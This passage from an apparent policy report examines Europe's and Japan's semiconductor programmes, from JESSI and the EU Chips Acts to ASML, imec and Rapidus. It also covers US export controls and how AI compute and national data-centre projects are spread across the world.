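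The project record in CORDIS, the EU's research database, describes more modest results. In a joint logic project, Europe's eight main chip companies were developing a 0.5-micrometre process, while research centres worked on the 0.25-micrometre generation. Leading American manufacturers were selling 0.35-micrometre chips by 1995. JESSI therefore seems to have brought its members close to the leaders in manufacturing technology, which was a real achievement. It did not make Europe commercially competitive again, although Europe kept its tenth of the market. Many people saw memory chips as the point of the programme, but Siemens turned to IBM for help with the next generation of them.

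JESSI also gave Europe a little bargaining power. SEMATECH was closed to foreign firms, and the Europeans asked for reciprocal membership. Once it was clear that JESSI would go ahead, SEMATECH began discussing common interests with JESSI's three leading members but did not admit them until the late 1990s. The European Commission got quicker results from its control of the market. In early 1990 it reached an agreement with 11 Japanese manufacturers that set minimum prices for their chips in Europe.

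The EUREKA programmes MEDEA (1997), MEDEA+ (2001) and CATRENE (2008) followed JESSI. They kept the same basic arrangement but put more weight on chips for phones, cars and smart cards, in which European firms were already strong. In 2013 the European Commission returned to a more general goal, which was to bring Europe's share of chip production closer to its share of the world economy. This meant doubling the value of production by 2020–2025. European capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but capacity elsewhere grew faster, so Europe's share fell. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) concludes that the strategy failed in its main objective.

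### Sales by European firms and production in Europe

JESSI's 10% and the current figure measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that nothing has changed in 30 years. The figures from the 1990s are for sales by European companies, wherever their factories were. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) puts the EU at less than 10% of world semiconductor production, which includes foreign companies' factories in Europe and leaves out European companies' factories abroad. An STMicroelectronics plant in Singapore counts towards the first measure, and the American company GlobalFoundries' plant in Dresden counts towards the second.

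| Share | Year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 1991 | Sales by eight European chip companies |
| About 10% | 1993 | World market share of European suppliers |
| About 9% | 2020 | Manufacturing capacity in the EU |
| 9.8% | 2022 | Revenue across the whole semiconductor value chain |
| 11.7% | 2030, forecast in 2024 | Revenue across the whole semiconductor value chain |
| About 8% | 2030, projected in 2026 | Manufacturing capacity in the EU |

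The value chain in the 9.8% figure, which EUbusiness reports as the starting point for the forecast, includes activities such as equipment and design as well as chipmaking. Higher sales by Dutch machine makers can therefore raise Europe's share even if European factories make no more chips. The older sales figures have a different flaw, which the AIP's magazine warned about in 1990. The standard statistics often left out American companies, such as IBM, that made chips for their own use. Including those companies would make everyone else's share smaller.

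The European Commission mixed up the two measures in its best-known target, which was to double Europe's share of production of the most advanced chips from 10% in 2020 to 20% in 2030. The auditors found that the 10% was the revenue share of companies headquartered in the EU. The Commission defined cutting-edge chips as those below 5 nanometres, and in 2020 no factory in the EU could make chips below 22 nanometres, so Europe's actual share of the most advanced production was roughly zero.

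### The Chips Act of 2023

The Commission proposed the Chips Act in February 2022, after a chip shortage had cut German car production to its lowest level since 1975. It made the 20% target the act's overall goal without carrying out the usual impact assessment or fully examining why the 2013 strategy had failed. The auditors estimate that reaching 20% would have required roughly quadrupling European capacity by 2030, and they report that chipmakers and national authorities saw the figure as an aspiration. The carmakers had not been short of cutting-edge chips, and European companies surveyed by the Commission in 2022 mostly expected to need chips of 65–90 nanometres.

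The headline sum was €43 billion of policy-driven investment by 2030, and private companies were expected to add about the same amount. The Commission was responsible for only about €4.5 billion of the €43 billion. Most of the rest had to come from member states and companies, and the Commission had no power to direct it. The world's top chip manufacturers budgeted €405 billion for investment between 2020 and 2023. ASML estimated in 2022 that Europe would need to invest $264 billion to reach a 20% share, and $66 billion just to stay at 8%.

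Nobody has a full account of how much of the €43 billion has been spent, because the European Commission does not collect complete figures on national aid. According to the evaluation in its *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report* (2026), close to 80% of the money appears to be committed. The Commission also credits the act with more than €80 billion in announced or planned investment, but about €25 billion of that is for projects still in preparation.

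The firmest evidence is a list of 11 new plants for which the Commission has approved state aid. They represent more than €32 billion of public and private investment. According to the evaluation, annual investment is now five times what it was before the act, but the averages given are €2.1 billion before and €8.5 billion after, which is a fourfold rise. The earlier average also covers only private money, while the later one appears to include subsidies. Investment has clearly risen a lot, but some companies might have built their plants without the aid. The auditors think this is more likely because companies may start construction before the Commission has approved the subsidy.

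The largest project on the list is ESMC in Dresden, a joint venture led by TSMC with Bosch, Infineon and NXP. It will cost more than €10 billion, start production in late 2027 and reach full capacity in 2029. Its chips will have nominal feature sizes between 12 and 28 nanometres, which suits carmakers and industrial firms. Other plants on the list will make silicon carbide power chips, sensors or chip packages. None of the 11 will make the kind of processor developers use to train frontier models.

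Intel had planned to fill that gap. In March 2022 it announced a factory in Magdeburg for 1.5-nanometre chips, and the German government offered it €10 billion. Intel paused the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, along with a packaging plant in Poland. Intel was losing money, but the evaluation also points to a more general problem: the plant was supposed to make chips for other companies, and no customers had committed to buying them. Building in Europe was also expensive. By one estimate, a company needs to spend €1.45 in the EU to get what €1 buys in Taiwan.

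Europe has few customers for the most advanced chips because it has few companies that design them. European firms earn about 1% of the worldwide revenue of "fabless" companies, which design chips but, like Nvidia, have no factories of their own. Subsidising a factory does little to create a European company like Nvidia, and without such a company the factory depends on orders from abroad.

The auditors called the act "very unlikely to be sufficient" to reach the 20% target and cited the Commission's forecast of 11.7% by 2030. That forecast dates from July 2024, two months before Intel paused its project, so it may now be too high. In its evaluation, the Commission expects European manufacturing capacity to grow by 38% by 2030, but world capacity will grow at a similar rate, leaving Europe's share at about 8%. Europe's share of revenue could still fall, because most of the new plants will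 make older types of chip that earn less.

The act has done better on its less ambitious goals. It has used €3.7 billion of public money to help set up five pilot lines, where companies can test new manufacturing methods before investing in full production. Every member state now has a centre that gives small companies access to expertise. The evaluation also cites a study by the market research firm IDC, which estimated that without the act Europe's share of value-chain revenue would have fallen from 8.5% to 5.9%. But that estimate comes from a model, and most of the new plants have not yet made any chips.

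Lotito (2026), in *The European Chips Act*, makes a similar criticism of the whole evaluation, which covers little more than two years. The Commission calls this limitation "rather marginal", but Lotito, who works for the European Parliament's research service, considers it central because two years is too short to show whether the act has reduced dependence or moved research into production. It is too early to judge the act's long-term effects, but it is already clear that the act will miss its 2030 target. The Commission proposed a replacement, Chips Act 2.0, in June 2026.

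### How ASML grew out of Philips

In the 1970s Philips's researchers built a wafer stepper, a machine that projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer one small area at a time. Philips had doubts about selling such machines, and in 1984 it moved the work into a joint venture, ASML, with the smaller Dutch equipment maker ASM International. ASM International ran short of money and left in 1988, but Philips kept ASML going.

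The new company had no large home market, so it had to sell to chipmakers abroad. Philips helped here too, as a founding investor in TSMC, which became an important early customer. ASML bought many of its main parts from specialists, most importantly its lenses from the German company Zeiss, and concentrated on designing the whole machine and making it work. Its PAS 5500 model of 1991 sold well and made it profitable. By the early 2000s ASML had overtaken the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, which had led the market when ASML started.

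Public programmes contributed to ASML's success. MEDEA+ supported early European work on EUV lithography, and later EU programmes paid for part of the research on the 5- and 3-nanometre generations. The auditors examined two projects from these later programmes, each led by a Dutch equipment manufacturer with about two dozen partners. They noted that chipmakers use the resulting equipment mainly outside the EU, so the projects contribute to production elsewhere. This is a weakness when measured against the 20% target, but ASML became indispensable because the leading factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States all bought its machines.

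National support was larger than EU support. The auditors found that two unnamed Dutch semiconductor companies received €3.1 billion in corporate tax reductions between 2018 and 2022. That is about €620 million a year, whereas EU funding for the whole Dutch semiconductor industry averaged €66 million a year between 2015 and 2022.

### Imec's shared research

The Flemish government founded imec in Leuven, Belgium, in the same year ASML began. Imec researches chip manufacturing in its own clean rooms, and companies from any country can pay to join its programmes and send engineers to Leuven. Intel, Samsung, TSMC and ASML have all taken part. Members share the results of the common research, but a company can also pay for separate work and keep the rights to it. Most of imec's income comes from contracts with companies, and a much smaller part comes from the Flemish grant.

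This arrangement avoids some of the problems that the Japanese and American consortia had. Chipmakers and equipment makers work on the same production line, so each learns how its step affects the others. Imec sells no chips, which makes it easier for competitors to trust it.

Imec now also runs the largest of the Chips Act's pilot lines, for chips below 2 nanometres, with €1.4 billion from the EU and national governments. Funding an institute the industry already uses is less risky than funding a new factory without customers. But imec has less leverage over the industry than ASML does. If imec turned chipmakers away, they could do similar research in their own laboratories or at rival centres such as the one in Albany, New York, and would lose time but not production.

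### The American EUV consortium

Chipmakers knew by the 1990s that the wavelength of the light in their lithography machines would eventually be too long for the patterns they wanted to print. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the best machines of the older kind. But air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and guide the light with extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. Many engineers doubted such a machine could ever run fast enough for a factory.

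Much of the early research took place in three American government laboratories: Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia. After federal funding declined in the mid-1990s, Intel formed a company called EUV LLC with Motorola and AMD in 1997. Other chipmakers joined later. The members agreed to pay the laboratories about $250 million to continue the research in return for rights to the results.

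The chipmakers also needed a company that could turn the research into a product. The United States no longer had a strong lithography maker, and the obvious candidates, Nikon and Canon, were Japanese. After a decade of trade disputes with Japan, American officials and members of Congress did not want to give Japanese companies research from national laboratories. ASML was smaller and came from the Netherlands, which did not worry American officials. The Department of Energy let it join in 1999.

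ASML had to promise to set up a research centre and manufacturing in the United States. According to trade press reports at the time, it also promised to buy from American suppliers 55% of the components for the EUV machines it sold there. In return, it got research that it could not easily have reproduced and that its Japanese rivals did not have access to.

ASML's ties to the United States then grew through acquisitions. In 2001 it bought Silicon Valley Group, the main remaining American lithography company, which had also taken part in the EUV work. The American government approved the sale after a security review, on condition that ASML try to sell a subsidiary that made precision optics. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, a San Diego company that makes the light source for EUV machines.

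EUV machines entered mass production only around 2019, twenty years after ASML joined the consortium. Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped pay for the final stage, agreeing in 2012 to buy up to 23% of ASML between them and to put €1.38 billion into its research. The machine that gives Europe its chokepoint is therefore partly American in origin and parts, which is one reason the US government has a say in the current disputes over where ASML may sell.

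### Specialisation and parity

Europe gained a chokepoint through ASML, which specialised in a single difficult product and sold it worldwide. JESSI, the 2013 strategy and the Chips Act aimed to strengthen Europe's position across the industry, and none of them brought it level with the leaders. This suggests that a middle power is more likely to become indispensable by supplying something every advanced chipmaker needs than by trying to make a bit of everything. TSMC uses ASML's machines to make the most advanced AI accelerators, while the plants that the Chips Act has supported will mostly serve carmakers and other industrial customers.

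But ASML is one company, and people study it because it won. Other companies specialised in lithography and lost. GCA, an American firm that led the market for steppers around 1980, lost its customers to Nikon and closed in 1993, despite help from SEMATECH. Nikon and Canon had strong home customers and long experience, but neither has sold an EUV machine. A government that had backed "specialisation" in 1984 would have had no good way of knowing which product or company to choose, and even Philips nearly gave up on the one that succeeded.

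Luck and politics played a part too. If American officials had trusted Japanese companies more in the 1990s, Nikon might have received the same research. Philips wanted to recover its investment in steppers, ASML wanted to sell machines, and no one in Europe set out to create a chokepoint. Another government could copy the policies, such as tax relief and research grants, without getting the same result.

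The general programmes may also have contributed more than their missed targets suggest. Philips was supporting ASML while it was a leading member of JESSI, and some of the joint programmes' money went to ASML's research. Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics, which descend from JESSI's three main members, still sell chips worldwide. It is hard to know whether they would have survived without help, because no comparable group of European firms went without it.

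The programmes may also have had the right aim but too little money. Even if every euro promised under the Chips Act had arrived, the total would have been about a third of what ASML thought a 20% share would cost. The European record therefore shows that parity is out of reach at the level Europe has been willing to spend, but not whether a middle power that spent much more, or aimed only at AI chips, would do better.

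## Could a middle power make its own AI chips?

A middle power that wanted to make only AI chips would still need nearly every part of the semiconductor industry. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, fills many of the large clusters built in 2025 and 2026. It has two processor dies (pieces of patterned silicon), each close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside them. Its successor, Rubin, has the same basic layout. Nvidia designed Blackwell with mostly American software, TSMC makes the dies in Taiwan, and most of the memory comes from South Korea.

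*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the whole AI supply chain into 137 elements in 14 layers and finds that only the United States and China have companies in most or all of the layers. For a single accelerator, six steps are enough to show who controls each part of production.

| Step | Leader | EU | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and software | Nvidia | Start-ups | Fujitsu, Preferred Networks | Rebellions, FuriosaAI | MediaTek, contract designers |
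| Design tools | Synopsys, Cadence (US) | Siemens EDA, largely American in origin | Little | Little | Little |
| Leading-edge foundry | TSMC | Intel's Irish plant, on older technology | Rapidus, not yet in production | Samsung | TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | None | American-owned plants | SK Hynix, Samsung | American-owned plants |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Research lines, some machines | Substrates and films | Samsung, SK Hynix | TSMC, ASE |
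| Machines and materials | ASML, with American and Japanese firms | ASML, Zeiss, wafers | Tokyo Electron, wafers, photoresists | Some tools for memory | Some parts and materials |

South Korea comes closest to being able to make its own AI chips, since one company, Samsung, makes both processors and memory and can package them together. But Samsung still needs Dutch, American and Japanese machines.

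### Designing a chip that people will use

Design is the cheapest step to enter. Designing one complex 2-nanometre chip costs several hundred million dollars by industry estimates, and a foundry then manufactures it. The software is harder, because AI developers have been writing code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, since its release in 2007. A rival chip with better specifications may still sell badly if that code runs poorly on it. Google and Amazon avoided this problem by writing their own software and being their own first customers, but no European company buys accelerators on that scale.

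Britain's Graphcore shows what can happen without such a customer. It raised about $700 million and built an accelerator that reviewers took seriously, but its 2022 revenue was only $2.7 million. The Japanese group SoftBank bought it in 2024.

The South Korean designers have done better, partly because large Korean companies buy from them. FuriosaAI turned down an offer of about $800 million from Meta in 2025, and LG then chose FuriosaAI's chip, which TSMC makes, to run its own language models. Rebellions, which merged with an SK group chip company in 2024, has Samsung make its newest accelerator and supply the memory. That accelerator is probably the closest any middle power has come to a home-made AI chip. Both companies focus on inference, which means running models that are already trained, so neither yet offers a replacement for the chips that train frontier models.

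Europe's designers, including Axelera in the Netherlands, VSORA in France and Openchip in Spain, are smaller and also focus mainly on inference. A joint European project called DARE began in 2025 with €240 million to develop processors and accelerators for supercomputers. In November 2026 the EU launched a €525 million design platform for start-ups under the existing Chips Act, according to Euronews' *Europe is betting €525 million on chip design start-ups* (2026). The money could help many small companies through their first design, but it is less than Meta offered for FuriosaAI alone. Japan's government is also funding design projects at Fujitsu and IBM Japan, according to Arab News.

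All these companies use design tools from the same three suppliers. Two of them, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. Siemens bought the third, Mentor Graphics, in 2017, but much of its development is still in the United States. A new toolmaker would need years of cooperation from TSMC or Samsung, because the tools have to model the details of each foundry's process. A foundry has little reason to help an unproven supplier when its customers already use the existing three.

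### Memory and packaging

Europe and Japan both used to make the kind of memory that goes into these stacks. Germany's Qimonda became insolvent in 2009, and Japan's Elpida did in 2012. The American company Micron bought Elpida and now reportedly plans to spend ¥1.5 trillion (almost $10 billion) on a high-bandwidth memory plant in Hiroshima and to ship from it around 2028. Even an experienced manufacturer with a site and a workforce therefore needs about three years and $10 billion for such a plant.

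A newcomer trying to make the stacked memory used in AI chips would first have to learn to make ordinary memory. China's CXMT, founded in 2016, took a decade to reach a tenth of the ordinary memory market, with generous state support. The newcomer's stacks would then have to pass the accelerator designer's tests, and even Samsung spent more than a year trying to get one generation of its stacks through Nvidia's.

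Packaging joins the processor and memory on a shared base with very fine wiring. Packaging can be as much of a bottleneck as the foundry, and TSMC's shortage of packaging capacity held back Nvidia's output in 2023 and 2024. But a packaging plant costs less than a foundry, and specialist companies such as Taiwan's ASE already do part of the work, so packaging is one of the more realistic steps for a new entrant, provided a foundry and a memory maker will send it their products.

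### Rapidus and the price of a new foundry

Japan is attempting the most expensive step, manufacturing. Eight companies, including Toyota, Sony and NTT, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido with technology licensed from IBM. Rapidus started a pilot line in April 2025 and switched on its first 2-nanometre transistors that July.

The Japanese state has provided most of Rapidus's funding so far. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026) puts cumulative state support at up to ¥2.454 trillion by April 2026. The government bought another ¥150 billion of shares in June, bringing the total to about ¥2.6 trillion, or nearly $17 billion. By February, 32 companies had invested ¥167.6 billion. Rapidus expects to need a total of ¥7 trillion, up from an earlier estimate of about ¥5 trillion, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest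 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). Much of the rest has to come from private sources. Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026) gives targets of around ¥1 trillion in shares and more than ¥2 trillion in loans.

Rapidus has delayed its chips for AI data centres. It had planned to start mass production of all its 2-nanometre chips between October 2027 and March 2028, but in December 2026 it said that only some would meet that schedule. Citing Nikkei Asia, Faisal (2026) reports in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* that the first chips will be standard ones for uses such as cars and robots. Chips for AI data centres will follow in the year to March 2029 or later, because Rapidus has not finished the design kit, the set of rules and models that customers need to design chips for its factory.

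Rapidus blames its delay on the rising demands of AI customers, but it also seems to have trouble with manufacturing. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has had difficulty turning working transistors into working memory cells. SRAM is the fast memory built into every advanced processor, so a foundry that can't make it reliably can't make accelerators. The reports rely on unnamed sources, and Rapidus keeps its research results confidential. Still, a missed SRAM milestone would be consistent with the later delay.

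TSMC is already mass-producing 2-nanometre chips for Apple. It plans to start on the next generation, 1.4 nanometres, in the second half of 2028, according to press reports collected by TrendForce (2025). If both companies keep to their plans, TSMC will be moving to 1.4 nanometres at about the time Rapidus begins making AI chips.

Rapidus also lacks a large customer. It was in talks with about 60 potential customers in mid-2026, but *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) found that none had committed to a large volume. A chip designer takes a serious risk by moving to an unproven foundry, since a design made for TSMC needs substantial rework before another foundry can manufacture it. Rapidus hopes to attract smaller customers by delivering quickly, which is a sensible niche, but a factory this expensive also needs big orders. SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* argues that the rising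 cost of leading-edge factories could force even Samsung or Intel to stop competing.

### What one factory could produce

Rapidus's plans allow an estimate of how many accelerators one leading-edge factory could supply. The ¥7 trillion cost is about $45 billion at the exchange rate Kyodo used. That figure appears to include research and preparation for the next generation, so it overstates the cost of the building and machines. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up* gives a starting capacity of 6,000 wafers a month, rising to about 25,000 within a year.

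The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The factory runs at 25,000 wafers a month for a full year, which makes 300,000 wafers, and uses all of them for accelerators.
- Each accelerator needs two dies of 800 square millimetres, about the size of Blackwell's. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 64 of them.
- Half the dies work. TrendForce reports a yield of 55–60% for Samsung's 2-nanometre process in late 2025. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, although designers can switch off a damaged part and sell the rest.
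- Memory and packaging are available for every working pair of dies.

300,000 wafers × 64 dies × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 4.8 million accelerators a year

The data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest in the United States, was planned to hold about 400,000 Blackwell chips, according to reports in 2025. The factory could make enough accelerators in a year to fill it twelve times. Even with 6,000 wafers a month and only a quarter of the dies working, it would make 576,000 accelerators a year, still more than enough to fill the data centre.

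A single successful factory would therefore be big enough for any middle power, but finding enough demand for its chips would be difficult. Noetra, the Japanese project described earlier, plans a cluster of about 27,500 chips, which the factory could make in about two days at full capacity. Nearly all its output would have to go abroad or into other products, and the biggest buyers of accelerators are American.

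Volume also determines whether the chips are affordable. To recover the $45 billion over five years, the owners would need about $1,900 from each accelerator at full output and about $15,500 in the weaker case, on top of the cost of wages, materials, memory and packaging. Nvidia charges tens of thousands of dollars for an accelerator, so $1,900 is small by comparison, but $15,500 would leave little room to compete, especially as buyers would expect a discount for adapting their software.

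The result also depends heavily on the assumption about memory. At eight stacks each, 4.8 million accelerators need 38 million stacks, which Japan would have to buy mainly from South Korea. Without them, the factory's processors could not be used for large AI models, however good they were.

### Chips Act 2.0

The European Commission wants to attempt something similar with Chips Act 2.0, which it proposed on 3 June 2026. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the proposal is meant to correct the 2023 act, which focused too much on building large factories and too little on design, packaging, materials and demand. Europe makes very few AI-related chips, which the research service expects to make up more than 70% of the semiconductor market by 2030.

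The Commission's proposal aims to make the European industry more competitive and less dependent, and to prepare for supply crises. To create demand, it would let public bodies buy innovative chips early and take security of supply into account in some tenders. It would also support "strategic projects" in areas such as advanced manufacturing and chip design. The highest-priority project is a European factory for AI and other chips that combines leading-edge manufacturing with advanced packaging. Pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033, at least a year after TSMC plans to be making 1.4-nanometre chips in volume.

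The proposal comes with almost no new money. Joonas Mikkilä of the industry association Technology Industries of Finland explains in Evertiq's *Europe’s Chips Act 2.0 must start with demand* (2026) that governments will settle the funding separately, in the EU budget for 2028–2034. The Commission's impact assessment models an example investment of €40 billion, close to what Rapidus expects to spend. The industry has asked for a reserved budget of €30–60 billion. Until the budget talks end, nobody can say whether the EU can pay for its advanced factory.

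Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both approve the act. The European Parliament's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) records that the proposal has gone to Parliament's industry committee. According to the European Commission, its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, was still urging the two institutions on 4 December to agree quickly.

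Some governments have doubts about the factory itself. Science|Business' *Chips Act 2.0 hits right notes* reports that Amandine Reix, a senior French official, likes the proposal as a whole but wants evidence that there is "really demand in Europe" for an advanced foundry. Intel's cancelled plant in Magdeburg had the same problem. According to Mikkilä, investors won't build factories without customers, and customers won't design advanced chips for European factories that can't yet make them. Public orders might solve this for defence or telecoms chips, but they are unlikely to fill a factory that can make millions of accelerators a year.

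### American tools in a domestic factory

Even if Japan or the EU succeeded, the United States could still interfere, because a modern chip factory depends on American suppliers long after it opens. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. Those machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from the maker's engineers. In October 2022, days after new American export controls came out, Lam and KLA stopped supporting machines they had already installed at YMTC, a Chinese memory chip maker. Owning the machines did not give YMTC the means to keep them running well.

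The US government could also, in principle, use its Foreign Direct Product Rule to tell a Japanese foundry which customers it may serve. Japan's government holds a "golden share" in Rapidus that lets it veto major decisions. The share protects the company from an unwelcome buyer, but not from a change in American export rules or a dispute over the IBM licence.

Design software is another point of control. In May 2025 the US government told all three main suppliers of design tools to stop selling to China without a licence. This included Siemens EDA, even though it is German-owned. The US withdrew the order about five weeks later because American industry badly needed China's rare earths, and China eased its controls on them as part of a truce.

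The United States is much less likely to cut off an ally's chip factory than a Chinese one. Doing so would hurt American toolmakers, and the factory could keep running for some time on spare parts. But a state usually wants its own chips in case relations break down. A factory that relies on American tools would protect the state's chip supply well if an earthquake or war stopped production in Taiwan, but rather poorly if the United States cut the factory off.

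### China's chip drive

China has spent more on chipmaking than any middle power could afford. Its national semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, raised about 690 billion yuan (nearly $100 billion) in three rounds between 2014 and 2024, and local governments and state banks added more. China also has a captive market, which Rapidus lacks. American controls keep Nvidia's best chips out, and in 2025 Beijing told large Chinese companies to avoid some of the Nvidia chips they could still buy. Huawei therefore has customers for every accelerator it can make.

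China has made a lot of progress in chipmaking even though it can't buy EUV machines. SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips by 2022, about four years after TSMC. It uses older lithography machines and exposes the finest layers several times, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Yet its output of AI compute is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, and it depends on memory that Chinese companies are only beginning to make. Press reports in late 2025 described a Chinese prototype of an EUV machine that had produced EUV light but no working chips.

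The comparison is imperfect because a friendly middle power can buy the machines that China can't. Rapidus has EUV machines from ASML, IBM's technology and help from Nvidia with the computing behind its lithography. With enough money and patience, it could well make better chips than SMIC. But Rapidus gets this help because it belongs to the American-led supply chain, and it would lose much of that help if Japan tried to use its chips against American interests. China has more independence but worse chips, and no country yet has both independence and the best chips.

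### Insurance, bargaining and spillovers

The best argument for trying is insurance. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan, so a Chinese blockade or invasion could stop supplies for years. Japan has committed about ¥520 billion a year to Rapidus over five years. If the annual chance of losing Taiwan's chips were 1%, the factory would need to prevent ¥52 trillion of damage, roughly a twelfth of Japan's yearly output, to justify that spending as insurance. At 3%, it would need to prevent about ¥17 trillion.

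Those amounts are large but not absurd for a country that makes so many cars and machines. The calculation assumes the factory is working when the crisis comes and Korean memory still arrives. The insurance also covers far more than AI. A Japanese carmaker that runs out of processors may well suffer before an AI developer does, because the developer's existing accelerators would keep working.

Being a second source of chips could also give a middle power some leverage. In 2025 Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, said that tension between the United States and China was leading customers to look for another supplier, according to Reuters' *Japan's Rapidus in talks with Apple, Google to mass-produce chips, Nikkei reports*. If Rapidus became a good alternative to TSMC, American companies and their government would care about its future. But Rapidus couldn't easily threaten to stop selling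 to customers who valued it as a backup, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel would all want their orders.

Spillovers are harder to value. Rapidus trains engineers and gives Japanese makers of machines and materials a nearby place to test their products. Philips lost most of its chip business, but ASML, which it helped found, remains. A government that mainly wants these benefits could get many of them from a shared research line such as imec's, at a small fraction of a factory's cost and without having to find customers for millions of chips.

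Mikkilä argues for holding a few steps of the supply chain instead. He thinks sovereignty comes from "being indispensable", and that Europe already supplies machines, specialty materials and some kinds of chip that others can't do without. He speaks for an industry that would receive the subsidies, but the examples of ASML and SK Hynix support his point. Both have more influence over the supply of accelerators than Rapidus would have even if it met every target, because Nvidia could do without Rapidus. Even a tenth of Rapidus's ¥7 trillion would also be a very large budget for packaging, optics or chip materials.

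Specialising leaves a country exposed in other ways. Its strong position lasts only while its companies stay ahead, and governments are bad at predicting which step will become scarce. Few people outside the industry paid attention to high-bandwidth memory before 2023. A country that excels at one step would still have to buy its accelerators from someone else, and in a crisis it would depend on the seller needing its products just as badly. Specialising is still the better choice for most middle powers. South Korea and Japan have enough of the other steps to make a domestic accelerator worth pursuing as a backup, while the EU would need to find customers before it built a factory.

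## What does hosting data centres let a middle power do?

Few of the governments that talk about "sovereign compute" plan to make chips. Most buy Nvidia's accelerators for local data centres, or invite a foreign company to install them there. This costs far less than building a foundry and takes a few years at most. But the chips still come from abroad, so the host's gain depends on how many it gets, who runs them and what it uses them for.

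### How the world's compute is divided

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. Europe 2031 puts Europe's share at roughly 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025.

China has about 11% of the world's AI compute measured by the electricity its data centres can draw, but about 5% measured by computing power, because its chips do less work with the same electricity. Smuggling makes China's total harder to estimate. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025.

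The usual unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent, the output of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026). The computing power of the chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A country that builds one large data centre and then stops will soon lose most of its share of the world's computing power. Europe 2031 projects that Europe's share will be only slightly above 5% in 2031, even if companies complete most of the data centres announced there.

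### Location, owner and chip

These shares show where the chips are but not who controls them. To study control, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's 2025 study examined nine large cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe. They say these companies represent about 70% of the global market. They counted the companies' "cloud regions", clusters of large, connected data centres, and checked which ones offered AI accelerators.

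Compute is fairly widespread by location. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 cloud regions had accelerators, spread across 33 countries. Of these countries, 24 had chips suitable for training models, and the other nine had only chips for running them. The EU had 27 of the 132 regions, the United States 26 and China 22.

Compute is much more concentrated by owner. American companies operated 87 of the AI regions worldwide, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI regions run by their own companies. Compute is even more concentrated by chip vendor, because Nvidia supplied most of the accelerators.

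The study is better for comparing kinds of control than amounts of compute. A region with a few hundred old chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand new ones, so the EU can have more AI regions than the United States but only a small fraction of its compute. The study also leaves out smaller local cloud companies, public supercomputers and the private sites that frontier developers use for training. Including these would raise some countries' domestic share, but nearly all of them would still depend on American chips.

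### The main national projects

| Place | Project | Chips | Who owns or runs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 19 AI factories, built around public supercomputers | 24,000 in Germany's Jupiter | Public bodies |
| EU | Up to five AI gigafactories | More than 100,000 planned for each | Public-private ventures |
| UAE | Stargate UAE | One gigawatt planned | G42 builds the site, OpenAI and Oracle operate it |
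| Britain | Isambard-AI in Bristol | About 5,400 | University of Bristol |
| Canada | Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, C$2 billion | Spread over several sites | Public bodies and private companies |
| South Korea | Purchases announced in 2025 | About 260,000 | The government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 | Cloud companies, with the state subsidising users |

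Jupiter is already running, but the gigafactories are still only planned. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, forecasts five by 2027. That looks optimistic, because the European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest by mid-2025 but did not open the formal competition that year. According to Europe 2031, Europe's total AI capacity should reach around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, most of it private and in the Nordic countries.

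The Commission has also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud infrastructure into four tiers, with stricter rules on European ownership and location for more sensitive uses. According to Tech Policy Press, the act is meant to keep non-EU providers from running sensitive workloads. It would help European cloud companies win public contracts but would not reduce their reliance on American chips.

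Stargate UAE is the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. In April, during a war in Iran, Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment. India, South Korea and Canada also have private projects of a gigawatt or more, but most have only been announced. Britain hoped to attract private investment through its 2025 Tech Prosperity Deal with the United States, but Leicht says the deal has since stalled.

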